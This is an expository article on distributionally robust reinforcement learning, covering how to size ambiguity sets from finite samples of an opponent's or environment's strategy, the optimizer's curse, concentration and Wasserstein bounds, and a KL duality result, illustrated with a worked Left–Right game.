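# Distributionally robust reinforcement learning from finitely many samples of the environment's strategies

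## Learning against an environment known only from samples

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning is a family of methods for choosing how to act from a limited number of observations of how the environment behaves. The decision-maker considers every probability distribution close to the observed frequencies and picks the course of action with the best worst-case result. The approach takes its model of an agent that acts for reward from reinforcement learning, and its use of the worst case from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research and statistics.

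### Agents, games and nature

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment (such as a robot's position or a patient's condition), chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities, called transition probabilities, that depend only on the current state and action. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together make up a Markov decision process.

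A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action. Its value at a state s is the total reward it can expect to collect from there, with later rewards counting for less. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right],$$

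where π is the policy, r(s, a) the reward for action a in state s, and γ the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. If no single reward exceeds 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case. Anyone who knows all the transition probabilities can compute the best policy without learning anything. The difficulty starts when they are unknown.

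A learner's environment can consist of other agents. In game theory, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. A best response is a strategy that earns the most on average against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player plays a best response, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium describes what happens if everybody chooses well, whereas twenty observed moves by a particular opponent are evidence of how that opponent does behave. A learner can use this evidence whether or not the opponent is near equilibrium.

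The environment's strategy is the probability distribution from which the environment draws its moves. In the simplest case, it is a single opponent's mixed strategy.

The environment can also be the joint play of a group. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2026) study a learner who designs the rules of a game, watches what the players do under those rules and then adjusts them, without learning what the players want. They use the term "partial strategy specifications" for the case where the designer sees only finitely many sampled actions instead of the players' full mixed strategies. The games are independent and last one round each, so no state evolves from one to the next. Snow and Krishnamurthy call their method reinforcement learning in a broad sense, meaning optimisation from data without knowledge of the system's parameters.

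The environment's strategy can be the transition probabilities of a decision process, where the player who draws the next state is conventionally called "nature". *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example with a starting state, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. One action leads from the start to the good state with probability p and to the bad state otherwise, and the other action swaps the two probabilities. Both states lead back to the start. Which action is better depends on whether p is above one half. Real problems have many more unknowns, since S states and A actions give S × A separate distributions, and a sample from one need not give any information about the others.

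### Fourteen Lefts in twenty

In one example, an opponent has two moves, Left and Right, and plays Left with an unknown probability p. The learner has two replies. The game has one state and lasts one step, so the discount factor has no effect.

| Reply | Pays against Left | Pays against Right | True expected payoff | Estimate after 14 Lefts in 20 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 2p − 1 | 0.4 |
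| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The learner has watched 20 moves, 14 of which were Left. The empirical distribution gives each observed move a weight of 1/20, so it puts 0.7 on Left. Under the plug-in method, the learner optimises as if this were the true distribution. Reply A is then worth 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, twice as much as B, so the learner plays A.

But A is the better reply only if p is above 0.6, and 14 Lefts in 20 is rather weak evidence for that. An opponent with p exactly 0.6 produces 14 or more Lefts in a quarter of samples this size. Even an opponent who tosses a fair coin, against whom A earns nothing on average, does so about 6% of the time.

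### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The plug-in method tends to overestimate the value of the learner's best reply. Suppose p is exactly 0.6, so that both replies are worth 0.2 and the learner cannot choose wrongly. The estimate for A is unbiased, averaging 0.2 over many samples, but the learner reports the larger of that estimate and B's certain 0.2. A sample with many Lefts raises the reported value above 0.2, while a sample with few Lefts leaves it at 0.2. Over all possible samples of 20 moves, the reported value averages about 0.29.

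The general argument takes one line. Write v(π) for the true value of a policy and v̂(π) for an estimate that is right on average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\pi}\hat v(\pi)\right]\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\left[\hat v(\pi)\right]\;=\;\max_{\pi}v(\pi).$$

The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses to derive the same bias for decisions that minimise an average cost. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), Smith and Winkler introduced the effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. It is also commonly called the "winner's curse".

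When a learner picks the reply with the highest estimated value, it tends to overestimate that value, and the overestimate grows with the number of replies. Suppose each reply wins 1 or loses 1 with equal probability, so all are worth exactly 0, and the learner tests each one separately 20 times. On average, the best-looking reply appears to be worth about 0.13 with two replies, 0.34 with ten, and 0.55 with a hundred, because each additional reply is another chance of a lucky run. A modest decision process with ten states and four actions already has about a million deterministic policies. Their errors overlap because they share the same samples, so this is far from a million independent tries, but the learner is still searching a very large collection for the best estimate.

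Chen and colleagues analyse a safeguard that makes the growth explicit. From the average payoff of each option the learner subtracts a margin, and then picks the option with the highest remainder. For payoffs with normally distributed noise of variance 1, the margin for option a is

$$b_a=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}},$$

where A is the number of options, N_a the number of samples of option a, and δ the probability of failure that the learner will tolerate. The dependence on A is mild: at δ = 0.05, going from ten options to a thousand raises the margin by about 30%. The dependence on N_a matters more when the samples are uneven. In one of their examples, an option worth 1 has all the samples but one, and an option worth 0 has the single remaining sample. A learner who trusts the averages loses at least 0.075 in expectation however large the total sample grows, because that one observation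 is too high often enough. With the margin, and enough samples of the good option, the learner avoids the bad one with high probability.

This would be a textbook curiosity if people routinely checked their policies on fresh evidence. Often they do not. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven policies. All but two used an estimated model to work out what the new policy would have achieved. To see how far such figures can go wrong, they simulated the problem of assigning refugees to cities so as to raise employment, and built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem ran from 22% to 75%. (One of the teams behind those estimates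 has since produced new ones that avoid the model and, by Bastani and colleagues' account, do establish a gain.)

Some of that error has a different cause from the error in the Left–Right example. When the estimates are right on average, choosing the policy on one half of the data and evaluating it on the other half is enough. Bastani and colleagues show that splitting the data fails when the model itself is biased. The model may have the wrong form, which more samples of the same kind do not correct, or the fitting procedure may pull its estimates towards zero where data are thin.

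### The robust problem

Distributionally robust methods replace the single estimated distribution by a set of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{q\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_{\rho}(\hat p_N)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,q}\left[\text{return}\right].$$

Here $\hat p_N$ is the empirical distribution of N samples, and the ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}_{\rho}(\hat p_N)$ contains every distribution q within a distance ρ of $\hat p_N$. The return is the discounted total of the rewards, or the payoff when there is one step. A policy's robust value is what it earns under the distribution in the set where it earns least, and the solution is the policy with the highest robust value. The worst distribution may differ from one policy to the next. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) states the same problem for losses, with the minimum outside and the maximum inside. At ρ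 = 0 the set contains only $\hat p_N$, and the problem reduces to the plug-in method.

In the example, let the distance between two strategies be the difference in their probabilities of Left, and let ρ be 0.15. The ambiguity set then runs from p = 0.55 to p = 0.85. Reply A's lowest payoff in this set is 0.1, at p = 0.55. Reply B earns 0.2 for every p, so B is the robust choice. The robust choice changes from A to B when ρ exceeds 0.1.

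This caution gives the learner a guarantee. If the true distribution lies in the set, the chosen policy earns at least its robust value, since the minimum is taken over a set that includes the truth. The plug-in value has no such guarantee and tends to be too high. However, a cautious learner may turn down a good option. Against an opponent whose true p is 0.7, for example, playing B gives up 0.2 in every round.

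### Sampling error and a changed environment

The choice of ρ is now crucial, and the right value depends on which risk the learner needs to guard against. Twenty moves may give a poor picture of the opponent, or the learner may later face an opponent that plays differently from the one it observed. Papers described as "distributionally robust" address both risks, often with the same formula, so readers can easily mistake a guarantee against one for a guarantee against the other.

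Blanchet and colleagues distinguish between them. Against sampling error, the radius should shrink towards zero as N grows, because the empirical distribution converges to the true one. A radius that shrinks too fast gives nearly the same result as the plug-in method, while one that shrinks too slowly keeps the learner cautious for longer than the data justify. The rate is usually set with concentration bounds, which limit how far a sample is likely to stray from the truth. A constant radius is a mistake for this purpose because, as *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (2021) points out, the worst-case estimate then does not converge to the true value, even with unlimited data. In the example, a constant ρ of 0.15 would keep the robust value of A 0.3 below its estimated value, however large N became.

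Wang and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use an uncertainty set that shrinks as the number of samples grows. Their agent learns from a fixed record of past transitions and cannot collect more. They first build a set around the observed transition frequencies that contains the true transition probabilities with high probability, so the worst case over the set is a lower bound on real performance. They then show that a smaller set, which need not meet this requirement, is enough as long as its worst-case value exceeds the true value by at most a small margin. Snow and Krishnamurthy also account for sampling error, with a radius that covers the distance between a group's sampled play and its true joint strategy.

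*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) places an uncertainty set around the agent's own action probabilities, not the environment's. The set's radius at each state shrinks as the agent accumulates visits to that state. Shifting weight towards the agent's worse actions gives a cautious estimate of a policy's value, which is useful while the agent explores, but it does not protect against an environment whose transition probabilities differ from the estimated ones.

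Blanchet and colleagues themselves raise a fair objection to robustness against sampling error. In large samples, the robust solution has the same variance as the plug-in solution and an additional bias of order 1/√N, so it does not improve average squared error. The case for it must rest on other grounds, such as the guaranteed lower bound or the behaviour in small samples.

If the environment may change after the samples are taken, the radius must stay fixed however many samples there are. Suppose the learner had seen 14,000 Lefts in 20,000 moves. Then p is almost certainly very close to 0.7, and A is the right reply to this opponent. But if p may differ by up to 0.15 for tomorrow's opponent, B is still the robust choice, and another million observations of today's opponent would not change that. Chen and colleagues set up robust reinforcement learning this way, partly to account for the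 gap between a simulator and the real world. The samples come from the simulator, which is the nominal model, and the radius is a prescribed number that does not depend on the number of samples. More data bring the learner closer to the best robust policy for that radius, which may not be the best policy for the simulator.

The samples cannot determine the radius, because they contain no information about a change that has yet to happen. Blanchet and colleagues describe the choice as partly a matter of the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing guarantees assume a vanishing radius, which makes the method a tool against overfitting (fitting the accidents of a sample) and not against a real shift. Their bound on the loss in the changed environment has one term that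 falls as the radius grows, because the set comes nearer to the new distribution, and another that rises, because added caution reduces performance. Balancing the two terms requires outside information, such as the likely size of the shift. If that size is known but the direction is not, the radius can be set directly from the size.

A learner may face both a change in the environment and a shortage of data. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, handle the two problems separately. They use a set of fixed size around the nominal transition probabilities to cover the difference between the environment that produced the records and the one in which the agent will act. They also subtract a penalty, computed from the data, from the estimated robust values to account for states and actions with few records.

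## How large a set of distributions the samples justify

If an opponent keeps playing as it has so far, the only risk is that the sample represents its play poorly, so the learner can calculate the radius of the ambiguity set from the number of samples.

### From a concentration bound to a radius

The learner first fixes δ, the probability of failure it will tolerate, say 5%. A concentration bound then supplies a distance ρ for which

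$$\Pr\left[d(p,\hat p_N)\le\rho\right]\;\ge\;1-\delta,$$

where p is the true distribution, $\hat p_N$ the empirical distribution of the N samples and d some measure of the distance between distributions. The learner uses this ρ as the radius. With probability at least 1 − δ the ambiguity set now contains p, and the robust value is then a valid lower bound on what a policy really earns.

The bound holds for all policies at once, so it also holds for the one the learner picks after looking at the data, and the winner's curse does not invalidate it. The 95% refers to the random draw of samples. If many learners each watched their own 20 moves and built a set the same way, at most 5% of them would get a set that does not contain the true distribution.

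The same argument works when decisions unfold over time. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) studies processes in which an independent random disturbance, such as a day's demand in a warehouse, is drawn at every step from one unknown distribution. The process has costs instead of rewards, so the worst case gives an upper bound on the cost, and this bound holds for every starting state simultaneously. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (Yang, 2018) had already shown for one type of set that the confidence level does not fall as the number of steps grows, because the same distribution drives every step and the set only has to contain it once.

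Ramani also constructs a small decision process in which the plug-in value is a valid bound on the true cost of the plug-in policy with probability 75% for two samples and exactly 50% for any odd number of samples. For larger even numbers, the probability lies between these figures and falls as the sample grows. More data bring the estimate closer to the truth in this process, but never make it a bound that holds with 95% confidence.

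### Twenty moves and Hoeffding's inequality

For the Left–Right opponent, the distance between two strategies is the difference in their probabilities of Left. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far the average of N independent observations between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. Counting each Left as 1 and each Right as 0 gives

$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat p_N-p|\ge t\,\right]\le 2e^{-2Nt^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

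makes the right-hand side equal to δ.

At N = 20 and δ = 0.05, ρ is about 0.30. The observed frequency was 0.7, so the ambiguity set runs from p = 0.396 to 1. Reply A's average reward is 2p − 1, which is −0.21 at the lower end of the set. Reply B's reward is 0.2 whatever the opponent does, so the learner chooses B.

Reply A is at least as good as B when p is 0.6 or more. If the frequency of Lefts stays at 0.7, the learner can certify that A is at least as good once ρ has fallen to 0.1, at N = 185. ρ is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many samples. With N fixed, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases ρ by only 44%.

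These figures are on the cautious side. Only the lower end of the interval matters for A, and a one-sided version of the inequality reduces the 185 moves to 150. Hoeffding's inequality also covers every distribution between 0 and 1, and it is loose for coin-like data. Against an opponent with p = 0.7, the frequency in 20 moves misses p by more than 0.30 in about one sample in 800, while the inequality allows for one in 20. An exact binomial calculation raises the lower end from 0.396 to 0.457 and certifies A after about 100 moves. With only 20 moves, though, A's worst case under the exact interval is −0.09, so B remains the robust choice.

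The 5% failure probability holds only if the learner fixes N in advance. A learner who recomputes the interval after every move and stops as soon as it clears 0.6 has many chances to be wrong, so the overall failure probability can exceed 5%. One remedy is to allow a failure probability of δ/(n(n + 1)) at the n-th check, since these amounts add up to δ. In the example, this raises the number of moves required from 185 to about 860.

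### Several distributions and many outcomes

This remedy relies on the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The bound is crude but holds however the events are related. A decision process with ten states and four actions has 40 next-state distributions. For all 40 sets to be correct with 95% confidence, each can have a failure probability of 0.125%. If every action leads to one of two next states, the radius grows by only 41%, although the learner now needs N samples for each of the 40 distributions.

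An opponent with more than two moves needs a distance that compares whole distributions. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. Half of it is the total variation, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. For K outcomes, a bound that researchers usually credit to Weissman and colleagues is

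$$\Pr\left[\,\|\hat p_N-p\|_1\ge \varepsilon\,\right]\le (2^K-2)\,e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

The proof combines the two tools above. An L1 distance of ε means that for some set of outcomes the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by ε/2. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality limits the chance of this for any given set to $e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$, and there are $2^K-2$ sets to add up, leaving out the empty set and the full one. With K = 2 the result is the same as before. In terms of total variation, the radius is

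$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{\log\left((2^K-2)/\delta\right)}{2N}}.$$

| Number of outcomes | Radius from 200 samples | Samples for a radius of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 185 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 497 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 2,368 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 3,616 |

The figures assume 95% confidence. For large K, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of outcomes. This requirement is hard to meet when the environment is a group of players, because each outcome is then a combination of their moves. Three players with four actions each have 64 joint actions, and four players have 256.

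### Continuous outcomes and the dimension problem

Many environments draw a continuous quantity, such as a price, a wind speed or the position of a robot arm. Total variation is useless for these because the empirical distribution puts all its weight on N points, to which a continuous distribution gives probability zero. The total variation between the two is therefore always 1, its largest possible value.

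The Wasserstein distance avoids this by taking into account how far apart the outcomes are. It treats a distribution as a pile of probability and asks for the cheapest way of reshaping one pile into another:

$$W(p,q)=\min_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\kappa}\left[\|x-y\|\right],$$

where κ ranges over the transport plans, the joint distributions of x and y under which x has distribution p and y has distribution q. A sample point close to the true outcomes now counts as nearly right. If Left and Right lie one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance between two strategies is again the difference in their probabilities of Left.

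How quickly the empirical distribution approaches the true one depends on the dimension d, the number of coordinates that describe an outcome. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[W(\hat p_N,p)\right]\le C\times\begin{cases}N^{-1/2} & d=1,\\ N^{-1/2}\log(1+N) & d=2,\\ N^{-1/d} & d\ge 3,\end{cases}$$

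provided that very large outcomes are rare enough (a finite moment of some order above 2 suffices). Here C depends on the dimension and on how heavy the tails are. In ten dimensions, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many samples. Leaving constants aside, a million samples give a distance of 0.25 at the ten-dimensional rate and 0.001 at the one-dimensional rate.

The exponent's dependence on the dimension d is unavoidable for distributions in general. Take the uniform distribution on a d-dimensional cube and cut the cube into N smaller ones, each with a side proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. After N samples, about 37% of the small cubes are still empty. Turning the empirical distribution into the uniform one requires moving probability into the empty cubes from sample points outside them, and most of it must move a distance of order $N^{-1/d}$. But Fournier and Guillin note that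 for a distribution on just two points, the empirical distribution converges at the rate $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. An opponent with only a few possible moves therefore does not cause this problem, even if each move is a long vector.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, turn this kind of result into a guarantee for decisions. They need more than an average distance, so they assume that the probability of large outcomes falls off exponentially or faster, and use Fournier and Guillin's bound on the probability of a large deviation. For any dimension other than two, and for N above a threshold, the radius is

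$$\rho=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max\{d,2\}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the decision that minimises the worst-case cost over this ball has a true expected cost no higher than its worst-case cost. If the learner lowers δ slowly as data accumulate, for instance with $\delta=e^{-\sqrt N}$, this worst-case cost converges to the true optimum under mild conditions on the cost function.

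The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the tails of the unknown distribution. One can extract them from Fournier and Guillin's proof, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that the resulting ball is larger than necessary. Fournier's *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (2022) later gave explicit bounds on the expected distance.

### Protecting the payoffs instead of the whole distribution

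The dimension problem comes from requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. The learner needs only a valid bound on the expected payoff of each policy it might choose. The payoff is a single number however many coordinates the outcome has, and its average over $N$ independent samples converges to the expected payoff at the rate $N^{-1/2}$.

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, makes this precise. Suppose first that there is only one policy, and that its payoff changes by at most L when the outcome moves by one unit. Moving probability over an average distance of ρ can lower the expected payoff by at most Lρ. If the outcomes have no limit and the payoff keeps falling at its steepest rate far away, the worst case lowers it by exactly Lρ. Meanwhile, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average exceeds the true expected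 payoff by no more than

$$L\sqrt{\frac{\tau\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where τ measures how spread out the true distribution is. A radius of $\sqrt{\tau\log(1/\delta)/N}$ is therefore large enough, in any dimension. The ball will usually not contain the true distribution, but the worst case inside it is still at least as bad as the truth.

A learner who chooses among many policies needs the bound to hold for all of them at once. For a finite list, Gao applies the union bound. For policies with k adjustable parameters, the argument replaces the infinite collection with a fine grid, and the radius becomes of order $\sqrt{k/N}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The required sample size now grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas under the earlier rate it grew exponentially with the dimension. With ten parameters and a million samples, the radius is about 0.01, constants aside,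 instead of 0.25. The guarantee also has a remainder of order 1/N, so the true payoff may fall slightly below the robust value.

This needs several conditions:

- The true distribution must have tails about as thin as a normal distribution's. Technically, it must satisfy a transportation-information inequality, $W(q,p)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$ for every q, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Any distribution on a bounded region satisfies it.
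- The payoff must not jump when the outcome changes slightly. A version of the result that uses squared distances requires a smooth gradient instead.
- The collection of policies must not be too rich.
- In the basic version, the outcomes must be unbounded, with the steepest slope far out.

Gao acknowledges that the last condition may be restrictive and gives an example where the same rate holds without it. A game with finitely many moves violates the condition, so the learner in the Left–Right example should use Hoeffding's inequality and the L1 bound.

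*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) had earlier obtained the rate $N^{-1/2}$ in a different way. As Gao explains it, the paper looks for the smallest ball that contains, with high probability, at least one distribution, not necessarily the true one, under which the truly best decision is optimal. Suppose the 14 Lefts in 20 came from a fair coin, so that B is the right reply. A set that reaches from 0.7 down to 0.6 already contains a distribution for which B is optimal, so it need not reach 0.5. However, A's worst payoff over this set is 0.2, although A earns 0 against a fair coin. The radius therefore gives a confidence region for the best decision but does not give a lower bound on the payoff.

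The theory behind this approach is also asymptotic, describing what happens as N grows without limit while the dimension stays fixed. Two follow-ups are asymptotic too. Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, derive the large-sample behaviour of the robust solution and the best shape for the confidence region. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) gives a method for computing such a region, whose width shrinks at the rate $N^{-1/2}$. Robust methods are most attractive when samples are scarce, so a guarantee that holds only in the limit is a rather weak reason to use them. Gao's result, by contrast, holds for finite samples.

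The larger, distribution-wide radius still has the advantage that, if the ball contains the true distribution, the guarantee covers every payoff function, including any the learner chooses later. The smaller radius covers only the policies and payoffs in the original analysis.

### What the different sets contain

A set with a large radius can still leave out the true distribution. Suppose the opponent has a third move, Centre, which it plays 10% of the time. There is a 12% chance that Centre does not appear in 20 moves.

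KL and χ² divergences compare distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. The usual definitions are

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p_N)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i},\qquad \chi^2(q,\hat p_N)=\sum_i\frac{(q_i-\hat p_i)^2}{\hat p_i}.$$

The KL and χ² divergences are both infinite when q gives a positive probability to an outcome that the sample lacks. A learner who has never seen Centre therefore rules it out, however large the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that if the true distribution has a density, a KL ball around the samples contains it with probability zero. Swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence lets the ball include distributions that give unseen moves such as Centre a positive probability, but it still excludes continuous distributions. For finite sets of outcomes, Ramani lists full finite-sample guarantees for total variation, but only approximate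 ones for KL and χ².

These divergences remain popular because the worst case is easy to compute, and they are reasonable when every outcome has appeared many times. However, their radii are on a different scale from the others. Total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ and at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}/2$, so a KL or χ² radius that shrinks like $1/N$ corresponds to a total variation radius that shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$.

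A total variation ball allows unseen outcomes, each with the same maximum probability. For three moves and 20 samples, the radius is 0.35. If reply A has a payoff of −10 against Centre, the worst distribution moves 0.35 of the probability from Left to Centre, and A's robust value drops to about −3.4. Under a KL or χ² ball, the payoff against Centre does not affect A's robust value. Neither result is very satisfactory, and the choice between them depends on whether the learner has reason to think that Centre is possible.

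A Wasserstein ball also allows unseen outcomes, but the farther an outcome is from the observed ones, the less probability can move there. If the observed wind speed is 10.0, much more probability can move to 10.1 than to a hurricane. Yang argues that divergences, which ignore how close outcomes are, can fill the set with irrelevant distributions. However, a Wasserstein ball requires a meaningful distance between outcomes. This is easy to define for wind speeds, but the rules of a game don't determine whether Left is closer to Centre or to Right.

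The distance may also penalize far moves of probability too weakly. If a loss grows with the square of the outcome, its worst-case expected value over any ball of the kind defined above is infinite. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that moving a share ρ/R of the probability out to a distance R shifts the distribution by only ρ but adds ρR to the expected loss, and R can be arbitrarily large. Such losses need the version of the distance based on squared distances.

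Sometimes the learner has only averages, with no individual samples. For example, a casino might publish the mean and variance of a game's outcomes. The learner can then use a moment set, which contains every distribution that agrees with the known averages. If the averages come from samples, the learner can put a Hoeffding margin around each and divide δ among them by the union bound.

Moment sets do not shrink to a single distribution as samples accumulate. Suppose an opponent picks a whole number from 0 to 10, and the learner knows that the average is exactly 5. The opponent might always pick 5, or might pick 0 half the time and 10 the other half. The expected payoff of a bet that pays 1 if the number is 5 could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1, even though the average is known exactly. A learner that has the individual observations discards information by using a moment set, although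 Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that these sets appear to have a computational advantage.

### How people choose the radius in practice

Few people use the theoretical radius unchanged, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who proved the guarantee, advise against it. The constants are loose, the worst-case value may be a valid bound even if the ball does not contain the true distribution, and the formula uses only the number of samples, not their values. In their simulations of a market with ten assets, the two researchers built portfolios from 30 to 3,000 samples and repeated each experiment 200 times. The best radius shrank roughly as $N^{-1/2}$, rather than as the theorem's $N^{-1/10}$. Performance under the true distribution improved as the radius grew to a critical value, then got worse.

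The holdout method searches for this critical value directly. The learner solves the robust problem on 80% of the samples for a range of radii, tests each solution on the other 20%, and keeps the radius with the best result. Cross-validation repeats this with different parts held out and averages the chosen radii. In the simulations, portfolios with a holdout radius tended to outperform the plug-in portfolios, and cross-validation did slightly better than holdout. But both methods choose the radius by performance, so the learner loses the guarantee. The radius that performs best can be too small for the robust value to be a reliable bound.

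The learner can instead use the bootstrap to choose a radius for reliability. It draws N samples with replacement from the data, which leaves out about a third of the data, and solves the robust problem on the resample. It then checks on the left-out samples whether the robust value was a valid bound. After repeating this 50 times, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take the smallest radius for which the bound held in the desired share of resamples, such as 90%. In their tests on one simulated market, the bound held more often than the target required. This is encouraging, but it is not a theorem. The resamples are not independent because they all come from the same data, and any outcome missing from the data is missing from all of them.

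A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over the opponent's possible strategies, updates it on the observed moves, and takes a credible set that holds 95% of the posterior probability. With a uniform prior and 14 Lefts in 20 moves, the central 95% interval for p starts at 0.478, so A's worst payoff is −0.04 and B is again the robust choice. This interval is narrower than Hoeffding's and remains valid if the learner looks at the data to decide when to stop. But the 95% is an average over opponents drawn from the prior, so the set may miss the true strategy much more than 5% of the time against an opponent that is unlikely under the prior.

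Under the same posterior, p is above 0.6 with probability 80%, and A has an expected payoff of 0.36. A Bayesian who maximises expected payoff would therefore play A. A learner who makes the robust choice, B, gives up some expected payoff to protect against the 20% probability that p is 0.6 or lower.

### When the samples depend on each other

Every bound so far assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. Real opponents have habits, so their strategies may not be independent, and the successive states of a decision process depend on each other by construction.

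Suppose an opponent choosing between Left and Right repeats its previous move with probability 0.9 and switches otherwise. In the long run it plays Left half the time, but its runs of the same move last ten moves on average. For estimating that long-run frequency, nine moves of a long record give about as much information as one independent move, and a record of 20 gives about as much as three. Hoeffding's formula with N = 20 gives a radius of 0.30, but a radius closer to 0.8 would be appropriate. If the opponent instead picks a side once and never changes it, the learner has only one independent observation, however long the record is.

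Fournier and Guillin prove the same expected Wasserstein rates for stationary sequences of dependent observations, provided the correlation between observations fades fast enough that its sum over all time lags is finite. They obtain similar rates for Markov chains, where each state depends only on the one before, if the influence of the starting state fades quickly. The constant multiplying the rate becomes larger, and it depends on how fast the dependence fades, which the learner usually does not know.

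Fournier and Guillin do not give concentration inequalities for these cases, and expect them to be much more complicated. An expected distance alone yields only a weak guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the distance exceeds 20 times its expected value with probability at most 5%, so a learner has to set the radius to 20 times the expected distance for 95% confidence, and to 1,000 times for 99.9%. With Hoeffding's inequality, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raised the radius by 44%.

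## Finding the worst distribution in the set

After choosing a radius, the learner still has to find the worst distribution in the ambiguity set for every policy it considers. This is easy in the Left–Right game, where a strategy is a single number p. Reply A's payoff rises with p, so its worst case is the lower end of the interval. With a hundred outcomes the search runs over a hundred probabilities, and with continuous outcomes over infinitely many. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call this search nature's subproblem in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* and use duality, a standard tool for problems with constraints, to reduce it to a search over one or two numbers.

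### A price instead of a limit

Duality replaces the limit on the distance with a penalty. The search for the worst distribution then covers all distributions, with a penalty of λ times the amount by which the divergence exceeds ρ. The penalty is negative when the divergence is below ρ. The KL divergence is the easiest case to work out in full.

Write f(z) for the payoff of a given policy when the outcome is z. For any price λ > 0 and any q in the ball,

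$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q[f]+\lambda\left(\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p_N)-\rho\right),$$

because the bracket is zero or negative. The right-hand side makes sense for every distribution, so its minimum over all of them is a lower bound on the worst payoff in the ball. To find this minimum, take the empirical distribution and reweight it exponentially towards low payoffs:

$$q_\lambda(z)=\frac{\hat p_N(z)\,e^{-f(z)/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda},\qquad Z_\lambda=\mathbb{E}_{\hat p_N}\left[e^{-f/\lambda}\right].$$

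Writing out KL(q ‖ q_λ) and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p_N)=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\lambda)-\lambda\log Z_\lambda.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when its two arguments agree. The minimum is therefore at q = q_λ, and every price yields the lower bound −λ log Z_λ − λρ. If λ is such that q_λ lies exactly at distance ρ, then q_λ is itself in the ball and its payoff equals the bound. So the best of these bounds is exact:

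$$\min_{q\,:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|\hat p_N)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[f]\;=\;\max_{\lambda>0}\left\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p_N}\left[e^{-f/\lambda}\right]-\lambda\rho\right\}.$$

The expression is concave in λ, the only remaining unknown, so a line search finds the maximum. Each trial value of λ takes one pass over the samples. For payoffs between 0 and H, *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) limits the search to values of λ between 0 and H/ρ.

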